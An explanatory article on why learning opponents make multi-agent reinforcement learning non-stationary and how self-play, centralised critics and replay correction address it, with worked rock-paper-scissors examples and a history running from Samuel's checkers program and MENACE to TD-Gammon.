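# Self-play against changing opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from TD-Gammon to Go and locomotion

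## Why does a learning opponent break ordinary reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and most of its theory assumes that the conditions a program learns under do not change. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs learn in the same environment. Each is part of the conditions under which the others learn, so those conditions change whenever any program changes its play. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) lists self-play among the ways to address this problem. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, either the newest version or versions saved earlier in training. The paper traces the method from TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s,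 to programs that play Go and simulated bodies that learn to move.

### Learning alone

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a robot's controller. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, called the return. Later rewards usually count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

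The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) explicitly states the further assumption that the process is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities and rewards stay constant over time.

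A value function gives an agent's expected return from each state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells as an example. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a failed step leaves the agent in the same cell one step later, so V is about 0.98. The left-hand cell is one step further away and has a value of about 0.86.

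Equations like this one, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations. An agent that knows T and R can solve them by repeated substitution. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the only solution. Q-learning doesn't need to know T or R. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after every step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the size of the moves shrinks slowly enough. The proof also assumes that T and R stay fixed.

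### Learning in company

An MDP allows only one adaptive agent. Any other agent can only be part of the environment, so its behaviour is fixed, as Littman (1994) explained in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Littman proposed using the Markov game instead, in which several agents act in a shared state, each with its own actions and reward function, and transitions and rewards depend on all their actions. Lloyd Shapley had introduced this model in 1953 as the "stochastic game", as Stefano Albrecht notes in the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, and game theorists mostly still use Shapley's term.

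Take two players. The learner chooses action a, the opponent chooses action o at the same moment, and the game has transition function T(s′ | s, a, o) and reward R(s, a, o) for the learner. Write μ(o | s) for the probability that the opponent plays o in state s. If μ never changes, the learner can average over the opponent's moves:

P(s′ | s, a; μ) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · T(s′ | s, a, o)

r(s, a; μ) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · R(s, a, o)

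The first line averages the probability of reaching s′ over the opponent's possible moves, weighting each move by its probability under μ. The second line averages the reward in the same way. Both functions depend only on the state and the learner's action, so they define an ordinary MDP, and any method for solving MDPs applies. The optimal policy of this MDP is a best response to μ, meaning a policy that scores highest against that fixed opponent. If the opponent has a memory, the result still holds as long as the learner can observe the memory's contents, because they can be included in the state. If the learner cannot observe them, it faces an MDP with a partly hidden state, which is harder to solve but still stationary.

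P and r still depend on the opponent's policy μ, so when the opponent updates μ, the learner faces a different MDP with the same states and actions. In multi-agent learning, non-stationarity is this change in an agent's effective environment caused by other agents changing their policies. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes the situation as one fixed Markov game that presents each agent with a sequence of different MDPs. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from non-stationarity in single-agent problems, where the environment itself changes, as when a robot's motors wear out. When other agents change their policies, an agent's expected return can fall even if its own policy stays the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out.

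### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is a minimal example of the effect. The reward is 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The game has a single state, so only the averaged reward r matters. Suppose the opponent favors paper at first and later shifts to rock.

| Learner's action | Against rock 0.2, paper 0.6, scissors 0.2 | Against rock 0.6, paper 0.2, scissors 0.2 |
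|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Paper | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 |
| Scissors | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |

Before the opponent's shift, scissors is the best response and earns 0.4 a round on average. Afterwards it is the worst and loses 0.4 a round, even though the learner observes nothing different before choosing.

The learner may well have caused the shift in the opponent's play. If the learner has settled on scissors, an opponent that plays mostly paper loses most rounds, and its own reinforcement learning pushes it towards rock. Waiting for the environment to stabilise is therefore unlikely to help much, because the environment is reacting to the learner.

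### What happens to training

Garrido-Merchán calls the reduction to an MDP exact but its hypothesis "violated in every simultaneous learning run". The convergence proof for Q-learning then no longer applies, because the solution that the estimates move towards is itself changing. The proof also requires a shrinking step size, which makes the learner slow to adapt. A learner that has averaged 1,000 rounds of scissors against the paper-heavy opponent holds an estimate near +0.4. Once the opponent shifts, it takes about another 1,000 rounds of scissors, losing 0.4 per round on average, to bring that estimate down to zero. A constant step size of 0.1 does this in about seven rounds, but the estimates then keep fluctuating even against an opponent that never changes.

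Independent Q-learning, in which every agent runs Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment, has often worked well in practice despite having no convergence guarantee. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to agents changing gradually enough for the others to keep track. Guarantees do exist for games with certain structures. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) names two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's incentive to change. In general games, agents that learn only from local observations cannot be expected to reach an equilibrium.

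Deep Q-learning adds another problem because it relies heavily on experience replay, in which the agent stores records of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) and trains its neural network on random samples of them. Replay steadies training and lets the agent learn more from each step, but the records become outdated when other agents are learning too. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) express this as an inequality, in which the same state and action lead to different probabilities for the next state once any other agent's policy has changed. Their remedy is a centralised critic, a value estimator that receives all agents' observations and actions during training. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose three quarters of the stored rounds date from before the opponent's shift. Together, the stored rounds look like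 play against an opponent who chooses rock with probability 0.3, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.2. Scissors would earn 0.2 a round against that opponent, so the learner trains towards scissors even though it now loses 0.4 a round.

Researchers had kept the store short or gone without it, and so needed more data. Foerster and colleagues instead reweighted each record by the probability of the other agents' recorded actions under their present policies, divided by the probability under their policies when the record was made. In the example, an old round in which the opponent played paper gets weight 0.2/0.6, or one third, and an old round of rock gets weight 3. The average for scissors is then 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, as it should be. The correction requires a record of the other agents' policies, which is easy to keep in simulation but hard to get elsewhere, and the ratios can become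 very large when policies have changed a lot. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tried adding a "fingerprint" to each agent's input, a few numbers indicating how old a record is. Both methods made replay usable again in a set of StarCraft combat tasks.

Agents can also end up chasing one another. Papoudakis and colleagues describe two rock-paper-scissors players who each learn to beat the other's most frequent action: one favours paper, the other moves to scissors, the first answers with rock, and so on round. (The average over such a cycle can be sound play even when no stage of it is.)

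This kind of instability can arise even when agents share a goal. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023) analyse three such agents in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent multiplies its own noisy reading of a hidden number by a gain it chooses, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. The best gain is about 0.86 for everyone. If all three start at zero and repeatedly switch at the same time to the best response to the others' last gains, their gains run 2, −0.67, 2.89, −1.85, and the swings keep growing. This happens because each agent corrects the team's whole error as if the other two agents' gains were fixed. If the agents take turns, the gains settle at the optimum.

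Nekoei and colleagues prove that when agents take turns learning, the team's performance converges in any cooperative problem with bounded rewards, because no update can lower the shared score. The final policies may not be the best possible, but no agent can improve the score by changing only its own policy. Competing agents have no shared score, and two rock-paper-scissors players who take turns switching to a pure best response still cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back.

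### What counts as playing well

In an MDP, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In a post, Albrecht objects to papers that apply this goal unchanged to Markov games. An agent's return in a Markov game depends on the other agents' policies, so maximising it does not define a solution until those policies are specified.

Game theory usually addresses this problem with the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one third. Every action then earns an average of ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, so neither player can do better by switching. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors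 that value is 0, but uniform play also earns only 0 against the paper-heavy opponent, while always playing scissors would earn 0.4 a round.

Exploitability measures how far below the game's value a policy falls when it meets its worst-case opponent:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over μ of v(π, μ)

Here v* is the value of the game and v(π, μ) is the expected result of policy π against opponent μ. "Always rock" loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. Uniform play has an exploitability of 0, and the paper-heavy policy from the table has an exploitability of 0.4, its average loss per round to scissors. For a pair of policies, researchers commonly average the two players' shortfalls, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, defines exploitability that way.

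A policy can do well in ordinary matches and still be highly exploitable. Littman tested this in 1994 with a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy by Q-learning and another by minimax-Q, each against a learner of its own kind. Minimax-Q is his variant of Q-learning that keeps a value for every pair of the two players' actions and picks the policy with the best worst case. The Q-learned policy won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent, and the minimax-Q policy won 53.7%. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policy still won 37.5% of these games, but the Q-learned policy won none. Q-learning is designed to find deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

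In large games nobody can compute the worst-case opponent exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker at about 10¹⁶⁰. Much as Littman did, they instead freeze the policy, which turns the game back into a single-agent problem, and train an opponent against it. They also point out that exploitability can hide differences in strength. A strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The amount of training an opponent needs to beat each program is a better measure of the difference between them.

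The more familiar measure is the Elo rating, a strength score fitted to game results. On the scale used in chess, a player who leads by d points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and the less expected the win, the more points it takes. Because each player has only one number, Elo can only represent orderings in which, if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. If C tends to beat A instead, the three form a cycle, and the pattern is called non-transitive. Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of such a cycle. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to mix cycles with genuine differences in strength.

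Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, Elo rates the players as equals. If A and C never meet, A settles about 190 points above B, and B about 190 above C. The ratings then predict that A would beat C in 90% of games, but A actually wins only 25%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves more generally that whenever rating differences cannot reproduce the true win probabilities, at least two match schedules lead the same players to different final ratings.

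## How does self-play cope with a changing opponent without centralised training?

A learner whose opponent never changes faces an ordinary MDP. Self-play produces this condition artificially, for a limited time, by using frozen copies of the learner as opponents. The procedure is a short loop:

```
learner ← initial policy
pool ← { copy of learner }
repeat:
    opponent ← the current learner, or a policy from the pool
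    freeze a copy of the opponent
    play a batch of games: learner against the frozen copy
    update the learner from its own observations, actions and rewards
    every k batches: add a copy of the learner to the pool
```

Each saved copy of the policy is a checkpoint, and the checkpoints form the opponent pool. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats a wide range of methods as variants of one such loop. Latest-only self-play always chooses the newest policy as the opponent, while other rules choose checkpoints at random or favour recent or difficult ones.

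*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) used the loop to train agents that make a racing team's strategy decisions. Every lap, an agent decides how much fuel and battery energy its car may use and whether to change tyres. Two cars race in a simulator, one controlled by the learning agent and the other by a frozen policy that runs inside the simulator and reacts to the learner. The program adds the learner to the pool when its Elo rating exceeds that of the best earlier agent by 10 points. Before each race it draws an opponent at random from the highest-rated members of the pool. Training for 12,000 races took about three hours on one workstation, and the agents converged within the first 2,000.

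### Stationarity, matched skill and variety

Freezing the opponent makes the learner's problem stationary, so single-agent theory applies until the opponent changes. Fieni and colleagues note that replacing the opponent breaks the Markov property across iterations, but the property holds within each episode. Drawing opponents at random from a pool also keeps the problem stationary, provided the pool and the probabilities stay the same, although part of the state is hidden because the learner doesn't know which checkpoint it is facing.

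A large pool also makes each later change in the opponent smaller. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the pool holds 99 equally likely checkpoints. A hundredth checkpoint would be the opponent in 1% of the games, so adding it can shift any policy's average result by at most 0.02. In latest-only self-play, the newest policy is the opponent in every game, so replacing it can in principle shift the result by as much as 2.

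The longer the opponent stays frozen, the closer the learner gets to a best response to that particular opponent, which can be much easier to exploit than the opponent itself. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to the paper-heavy opponent is to play scissors every time. That opponent's exploitability was 0.4, but the exploitability of always playing scissors is 1, since rock beats it in every round. For this reason, Fieni and colleagues change opponents at every race instead of training to convergence against each one.

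Self-play also gives the learner an opponent of similar skill. A beginner that plays an expert loses almost every game, so the rewards carry little information about which of its actions were better. In the Formula 1 study, the best agent finished with an Elo rating of 1970 and the next best with 970, which means the weaker agent should win about one race in 320. In a symmetric game, a learner wins about half of the decided games against a copy of itself, and the copy improves as the learner does. This doesn't make the rewards frequent, however. Fieni and colleagues found that rewarding only wins destabilised training, so they also rewarded the agent on every lap according to the time gap between the cars.

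Variety in the pool stops the learner from fitting its play to one opponent. Lowe and colleagues observed that competing agents can become strong by overfitting to their competitors' behaviour, then fail when those competitors change strategy. They trained two or three sub-policies for each agent and picked one at random for every episode. In competitive tasks, agents trained this way did much better against single-policy agents than the reverse. Checkpoints give a self-play learner similar variety with little extra computation, because training produces them anyway.

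Latest-only self-play gives the learner an opponent of equal skill but little variety, and that opponent is stationary only until the next update. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method works well in transitive games but can make the learner cycle in non-transitive ones. It can also leave the learner stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

### Centralised critics

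The main alternative lets the opponents keep learning and changes the value estimate instead. An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return of actions so that training can push the actor towards better ones. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use information the agent will not have during play. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

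In the method of Lowe and colleagues, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), each agent i has its own critic:

Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

Here x contains the observations of all N agents, with further state information if it is available, and a₁ to a_N are the agents' actions. The output is agent i's expected return. The argument for including all the actions is that

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

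Policies affect the next state only through the actions they produce, so once those actions are given, the transitions no longer appear to drift when any policy π changes.

In rock-paper-scissors, the critic would store a value for scissors of 1 against paper, −1 against rock and 0 against scissors. These values stay correct when the opponent shifts from paper to rock. If the opponent now plays rock with probability 0.6 and paper and scissors with probability 0.2 each, the new average value of scissors can be calculated immediately as 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.4. An independent learner stores only a single number for scissors and has to relearn it by losing rounds.

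Some of the drift remains in longer games because the return includes later rewards, which depend on how the other agents will play. Training MADDPG's critic therefore requires the other agents' policies, and the critic's target changes when those policies change. The actor's update also depends on old play, because in the published algorithm this step takes the other agents' actions from the replay store. If most of the stored rounds date from before the opponent's shift, the actor still moves towards scissors. A centralised critic does not prevent overfitting either, which is why Lowe and colleagues added the sub-policies.

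A team that shares one reward can use a single critic for everyone, as in the COMA method (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. COMA also addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. For agent a it computes

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) · Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

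In this formula s is the state, u the joint action, u⁻ᵃ the actions of the other agents and τᵃ what agent a has observed and done so far. The sum runs over agent a's possible actions u′ and gives the team's expected return if the others act as they did and agent a samples a new action from its policy. Suppose attacking gives the team 10, waiting would have given it 4, and the agent chooses each half the time. The sum is then 7 and attacking scores 10 − 7 = 3, so the agent gets credit only for the difference its own action made.

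Joint inputs require more computation as the number of agents grows. With ten actions each, eight agents have 100 million joint actions, too many for a network to have an output for each. COMA feeds the other agents' actions into the network as inputs, so it needs only ten outputs, but the input still grows linearly with the number of agents. MADDPG has a separate critic for every agent, so the critics' combined input grows with the square of the number of agents. If each agent contributes 25 numbers, two agents need two critics with 50 inputs each, and twenty agents need twenty critics with 500 inputs each.

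Centralised critics also need every agent's data. Nekoei and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which cannot exchange such data with the traffic around them as they drive. A self-play learner needs only its own observations to estimate value, but the trainer must be able to run copies of the opponent.

### In what sense is self-play decentralised?

Papoudakis and colleagues classify self-play as decentralised because its network takes each agent's own observation as input. They define centralised learning as training one policy that takes in all agents' observations and outputs all their actions. In decentralised learning, agents train independently, each with a network that takes in a local observation and outputs that agent's action. Their table of methods includes one self-play study, in which Bansal and colleagues trained simulated bodies with a standard single-agent algorithm.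 The table lists this study as decentralised in both training and execution, with no information about the opponent, and MADDPG as centralised in training.

The classification fits the network's inputs better than the way training is organised. One program usually controls both sides of a self-play game. It copies the learner's weights into the opponent, decides when to replace them and stores every earlier version. Independent agents would not have such access to each other. Fieni and colleagues present self-play as an alternative to decentralised training, which they define as training several agents at the same time, and they count training only one agent as an advantage of self-play.

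Researchers also disagree about whether sharing networks makes training centralised. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) counts agents that learn separately but share one actor and one critic as centralised training, because the shared networks learn from every agent's data. The COMA paper of Foerster and colleagues calls nearly the same arrangement independent, because each value estimate depends only on one agent's own observations and actions. Latest-only self-play with a single network that learns from both sides of the board would be centralised under the first usage and independent under the second.

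In Go, centralised and decentralised training are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues use Go as their example of a game of perfect information, in which both players see every stone and know whose turn it is. A critic that received both players' observations would receive the same board twice. The players also move in turn, so there is no simultaneous action to include, and Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂) reduces to the Q(s, a) of single-agent learning. The opponent's future play is still uncertain, with or without a centralised critic.

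The distinction matters more when players hold private information. In poker, a centralised critic would receive both players' hidden cards, whereas a self-play learner normally estimates value using only its own. In the Formula 1 simulator, an agent receives the age of the rival's tyres and the gap between the cars but not the rival's battery level. Fieni and colleagues restricted the inputs in this way so that a team could use the agents in real races.

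### Do learners lose much without a centralised critic?

Most comparisons of centralised and independent training use cooperative tasks, so they test whether learning from one's own observations is a handicap, but not the effect of an opponent pool. Early results favoured centralised critics, which MADDPG uses. Lowe and colleagues had a speaker agent tell a listener agent which of three landmarks to visit. Listeners trained with MADDPG reached the correct landmark 84% of the time, against 32% for agents trained independently with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. In a competitive chase, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

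Later work reached a different conclusion using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. Independent PPO gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's observations and actions, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic the state of the whole game. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) tested independent PPO on a set of StarCraft combat tasks, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported strong results for PPO on the vast majority of its cooperative tasks. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a harder version of the StarCraft tasks, describes both independent PPO and MAPPO as strong on the original tasks. The 2024 introduction to centralised training finds that the two typically perform alike, although MAPPO can do better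 when researchers select the critic's inputs by hand.

The argument for MADDPG would not explain an advantage for MAPPO. *TANDEM* (2026) points out that MAPPO's critic receives the state but not the joint action. Given only the state, the probability of the next state still depends on the other agents' policies. PPO's small updates may matter more, because they also slow the change that each agent causes for the others.

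Extra information can make learning worse. In Ming Tan's early experiments with independent learners, recounted in the 2020 StarCraft paper, additional sensory input could interfere with learning by enlarging the state space. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) concluded from theory and experiments that centralised critics are not strictly better than decentralised ones. In a follow-up, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) proved that when agents observe only part of the state, a critic based on the true state can add bias and variance that a critic based on the agents' histories avoids.

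Comparisons from 2026 are still mixed. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that MAPPO converged faster than independent learners and kept higher long-term returns in a board game with both cooperation and competition. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studied teams in which the trainer controls only some of the members. A critic covering every member did at least as well as one covering only the controlled members in every combination of game and algorithm, and significantly better in many.

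*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) found the opposite using lookup tables instead of neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on small grids for 200,000 episodes. Independent learners stored values for their own five actions, while centralised learners stored values for a pair's 25 joint actions. Centralised learning made both predators and prey worse on both grids, and the predators coordinated no better. It helped only when both predators acted directly on the best joint action, which cut capture time by 42% on the smaller grid when the prey were faster and had unlimited stamina. This did not help on the larger grid because the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. A predator could catch prey alone, so coordination may have had little benefit.

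Some losses come from agents acting separately, however they are trained. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained four agents to inspect and repair one component each of a four-component system, and compared the results with a near-optimal plan computed centrally. When the system needed all four components to work, the agents' costs were on average only 0.3% from the optimum. When it needed only one, the agents had to avoid unnecessary repairs, and the gap was 10.3% on average and 6.3% for the best method.

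### Correcting replay and slowing the other learners

Papoudakis and colleagues list corrected experience replay beside self-play as a decentralised technique. The correction reweights old records to match the other agents' present policies, so the data better reflect the newest opponent. An opponent pool instead deliberately keeps old opponents in the data. Latest-only self-play with a replay store also keeps them, since the store contains games against earlier versions. These records can help a learner that must cope with many opponents, but a learner that must cooperate with its present partners may learn the wrong habits from them.

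Nekoei and colleagues instead have the agents take turns learning at a fast rate while the others learn at a slower one. Setting the slow rate to zero means only one agent learns at a time, and setting the two rates equal gives ordinary independent learning. On twelve cooperative tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 is the best result on each task, the scheme raised the average from 0.53 to 0.60 for independent PPO and from 0.36 to 0.40 for independent Q-learning. With PPO, it closed 58% of the gap to the best centrally trained method on the StarCraft tasks, but only 16% on a set of simple navigation tasks.

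Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the scheme has three settings to adjust and independent learning has one. When Nekoei and colleagues gave each method 50 trials, the Q-learning version of the scheme still did better on seven of ten tasks.

Freezing an opponent in self-play is equivalent to setting its learning rate to zero. Freezing teammates in a cooperative team slows training, because only one agent improves at a time. Self-play avoids most of this delay by copying the learner's new weights into the opponent, so the opponent catches up without separate training.

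## Why did TD-Gammon succeed by playing only its current self?

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by latest-only self-play, with no opponent pool. One neural network chose the moves for both sides, and its weights changed after every move, so the opponent changed even during a game. Given the arguments for training against frozen opponents, this method seems unpromising, and earlier experiments with self-play had also given little encouragement.

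### Checkers and matchboxes

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned from its own games. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. After each move, it compared its score for the earlier position with a score obtained by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. A score that only counted the squares on the board would leave no gap, but it would be useless for choosing moves. To keep the program from learning such a score, Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage himself.

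He first tried to have the program learn while playing both sides, and described these attempts as "relatively unsuccessful". He then split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so Beta was in effect an opponent pool with one checkpoint. After Alpha failed to win a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it out of any local optimum.

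Samuel also added variety by making Beta start the first 14 games with each of the seven possible opening moves in turn. After 28 games the program was described as "a better-than-average player", but its weights were still unstable, and at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. A second version was steadier. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported much better methods, including improved learning from recorded games, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

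Donald Michie's MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine) learned tic-tac-toe with 287 matchboxes, one for each essentially different position the opening player could face. Each box held coloured beads, with each colour standing for a move, and the operator drew a bead at random to choose the move. After a loss the operator removed the drawn beads, and after a draw or a win added more beads of the same colours.

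MENACE, the matchbox machine often cited as an early case of self-play, played its first tournament against a human. Self-play came with a simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer, which Michie (1963) described in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. When both simulated players learned, they were near expert level after a few hundred games. Michie also found that learning was far slower against a random player than against an expert or any other player with fixed habits, because a player with fixed habits leads the learner through only a small part of the game.

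A table of positions works for tic-tac-toe, but backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, recall that researchers had largely abandoned self-play because it scaled badly and the programs had weak internal representations. Programs trained by self-play also tended to develop odd, brittle strategies that failed against good opponents.

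### One network for both sides

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a track in opposite directions. Landing on a lone enemy piece, a "blot", sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can block the opponent's way. A player who removes all their pieces before the opponent has removed any wins a "gammon", which counts double. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so a program can't practically look far ahead and has to rely on judging positions.

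In the simplest version that Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described, the network takes in a position and outputs an estimate Y of the probability that White will win. A training game runs as follows:

1. The program rolls the dice and lists every legal move.
2. The network scores the position that each move would produce. White plays the move with the highest score, and Black plays the one with the lowest.
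3. The program compares the score of the new position with the score of the previous one and adjusts the weights so that earlier scores move towards the new one.
4. When the game ends, the result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) takes the place of the next score.

The network that learned the whole game had four outputs, for an ordinary win or a gammon by either side. Its input was 198 numbers giving the pieces on each point, the pieces off the board or waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it was.

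Step 3 uses TD(λ), a temporal difference method that Richard Sutton published in 1988. Temporal difference methods learn from the gap between successive predictions. The weight change after position t is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σₖ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), with k running from 1 to t

Here w is the list of weights and α is the learning rate. ∇Y(k) is the gradient of the prediction for position k, which gives how much that prediction changes when each weight changes slightly. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With λ = 0 the correction applies only to the latest prediction, and λ = 1 amounts to training every position directly on the final result.

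Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose the first three predictions in a game are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, and the fourth, after a good move by White, is 0.70. The error is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. For a weight whose gradient is 0.2 for the third position, 0.1 for the second and −0.1 for the first, the λ-weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.49 × (−0.1) = 0.221, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.221, or about 0.0022. The other weights change by the same rule, and together the changes raise the prediction for the third position most. If Black then wins from a position that the network scored at 0.9, the last error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the correction is nine times as large and in the opposite direction. The real result at the end of each game serves the same purpose as Samuel's fixed piece advantage.

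Existing theory did not guarantee that this would work. The convergence proofs for TD(λ) covered only prediction, using linear networks with linearly independent inputs. Tesauro thought a network could reasonably be expected to learn to predict games between two fixed players, but a network that learns from its own play keeps changing both the positions it sees and their outcomes. Such a network might settle into play that was "self-consistent but non-optimal". He thought this danger was greater when the two sides could still hit and block each other, because the best move then depends more on the opponent's strategy. He expected training on the full game to yield only a baseline for more sensible methods.

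### From random play to grandmasters

At the start, the network chose moves at random and won about 1% of games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. Games between random players lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit its opponent's blots and protect its own, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

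The best self-taught network started with only the rules and the raw board. It had 40 hidden units, the internal nodes between input and output, and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, and Tesauro estimated that a human expert would win about 75%. An identical network trained to copy a human expert's moves in more than 15,000 positions won 59.4% against Gammontool and 45% against the self-taught network. The self-taught network also won 50% of its games against Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games, used hand-made inputs for important backgammon concepts, and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

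These tests slightly overstated the network's strength. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Gammontool's algorithm moved for both players, so the network's poor racing play did not count against it.

Tesauro suggested that self-play beat imitation because a network that copies an expert can steer into complicated positions it can't play well, whereas a network that learns from its own games at least trains on the positions its own strategy leads to. The imitating network tended to play slow blocking games, as its human teacher did, while the self-taught network tended to run and attack.

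TD-Gammon proper came next. Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs to the raw board for version 1.0, and version 2.0 had more training and a search two moves deep. The matches against leading human players that Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported went as follows:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
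| 2.0, 1992 | Several top players, including Kit Woolsey and Joe Sylvester | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

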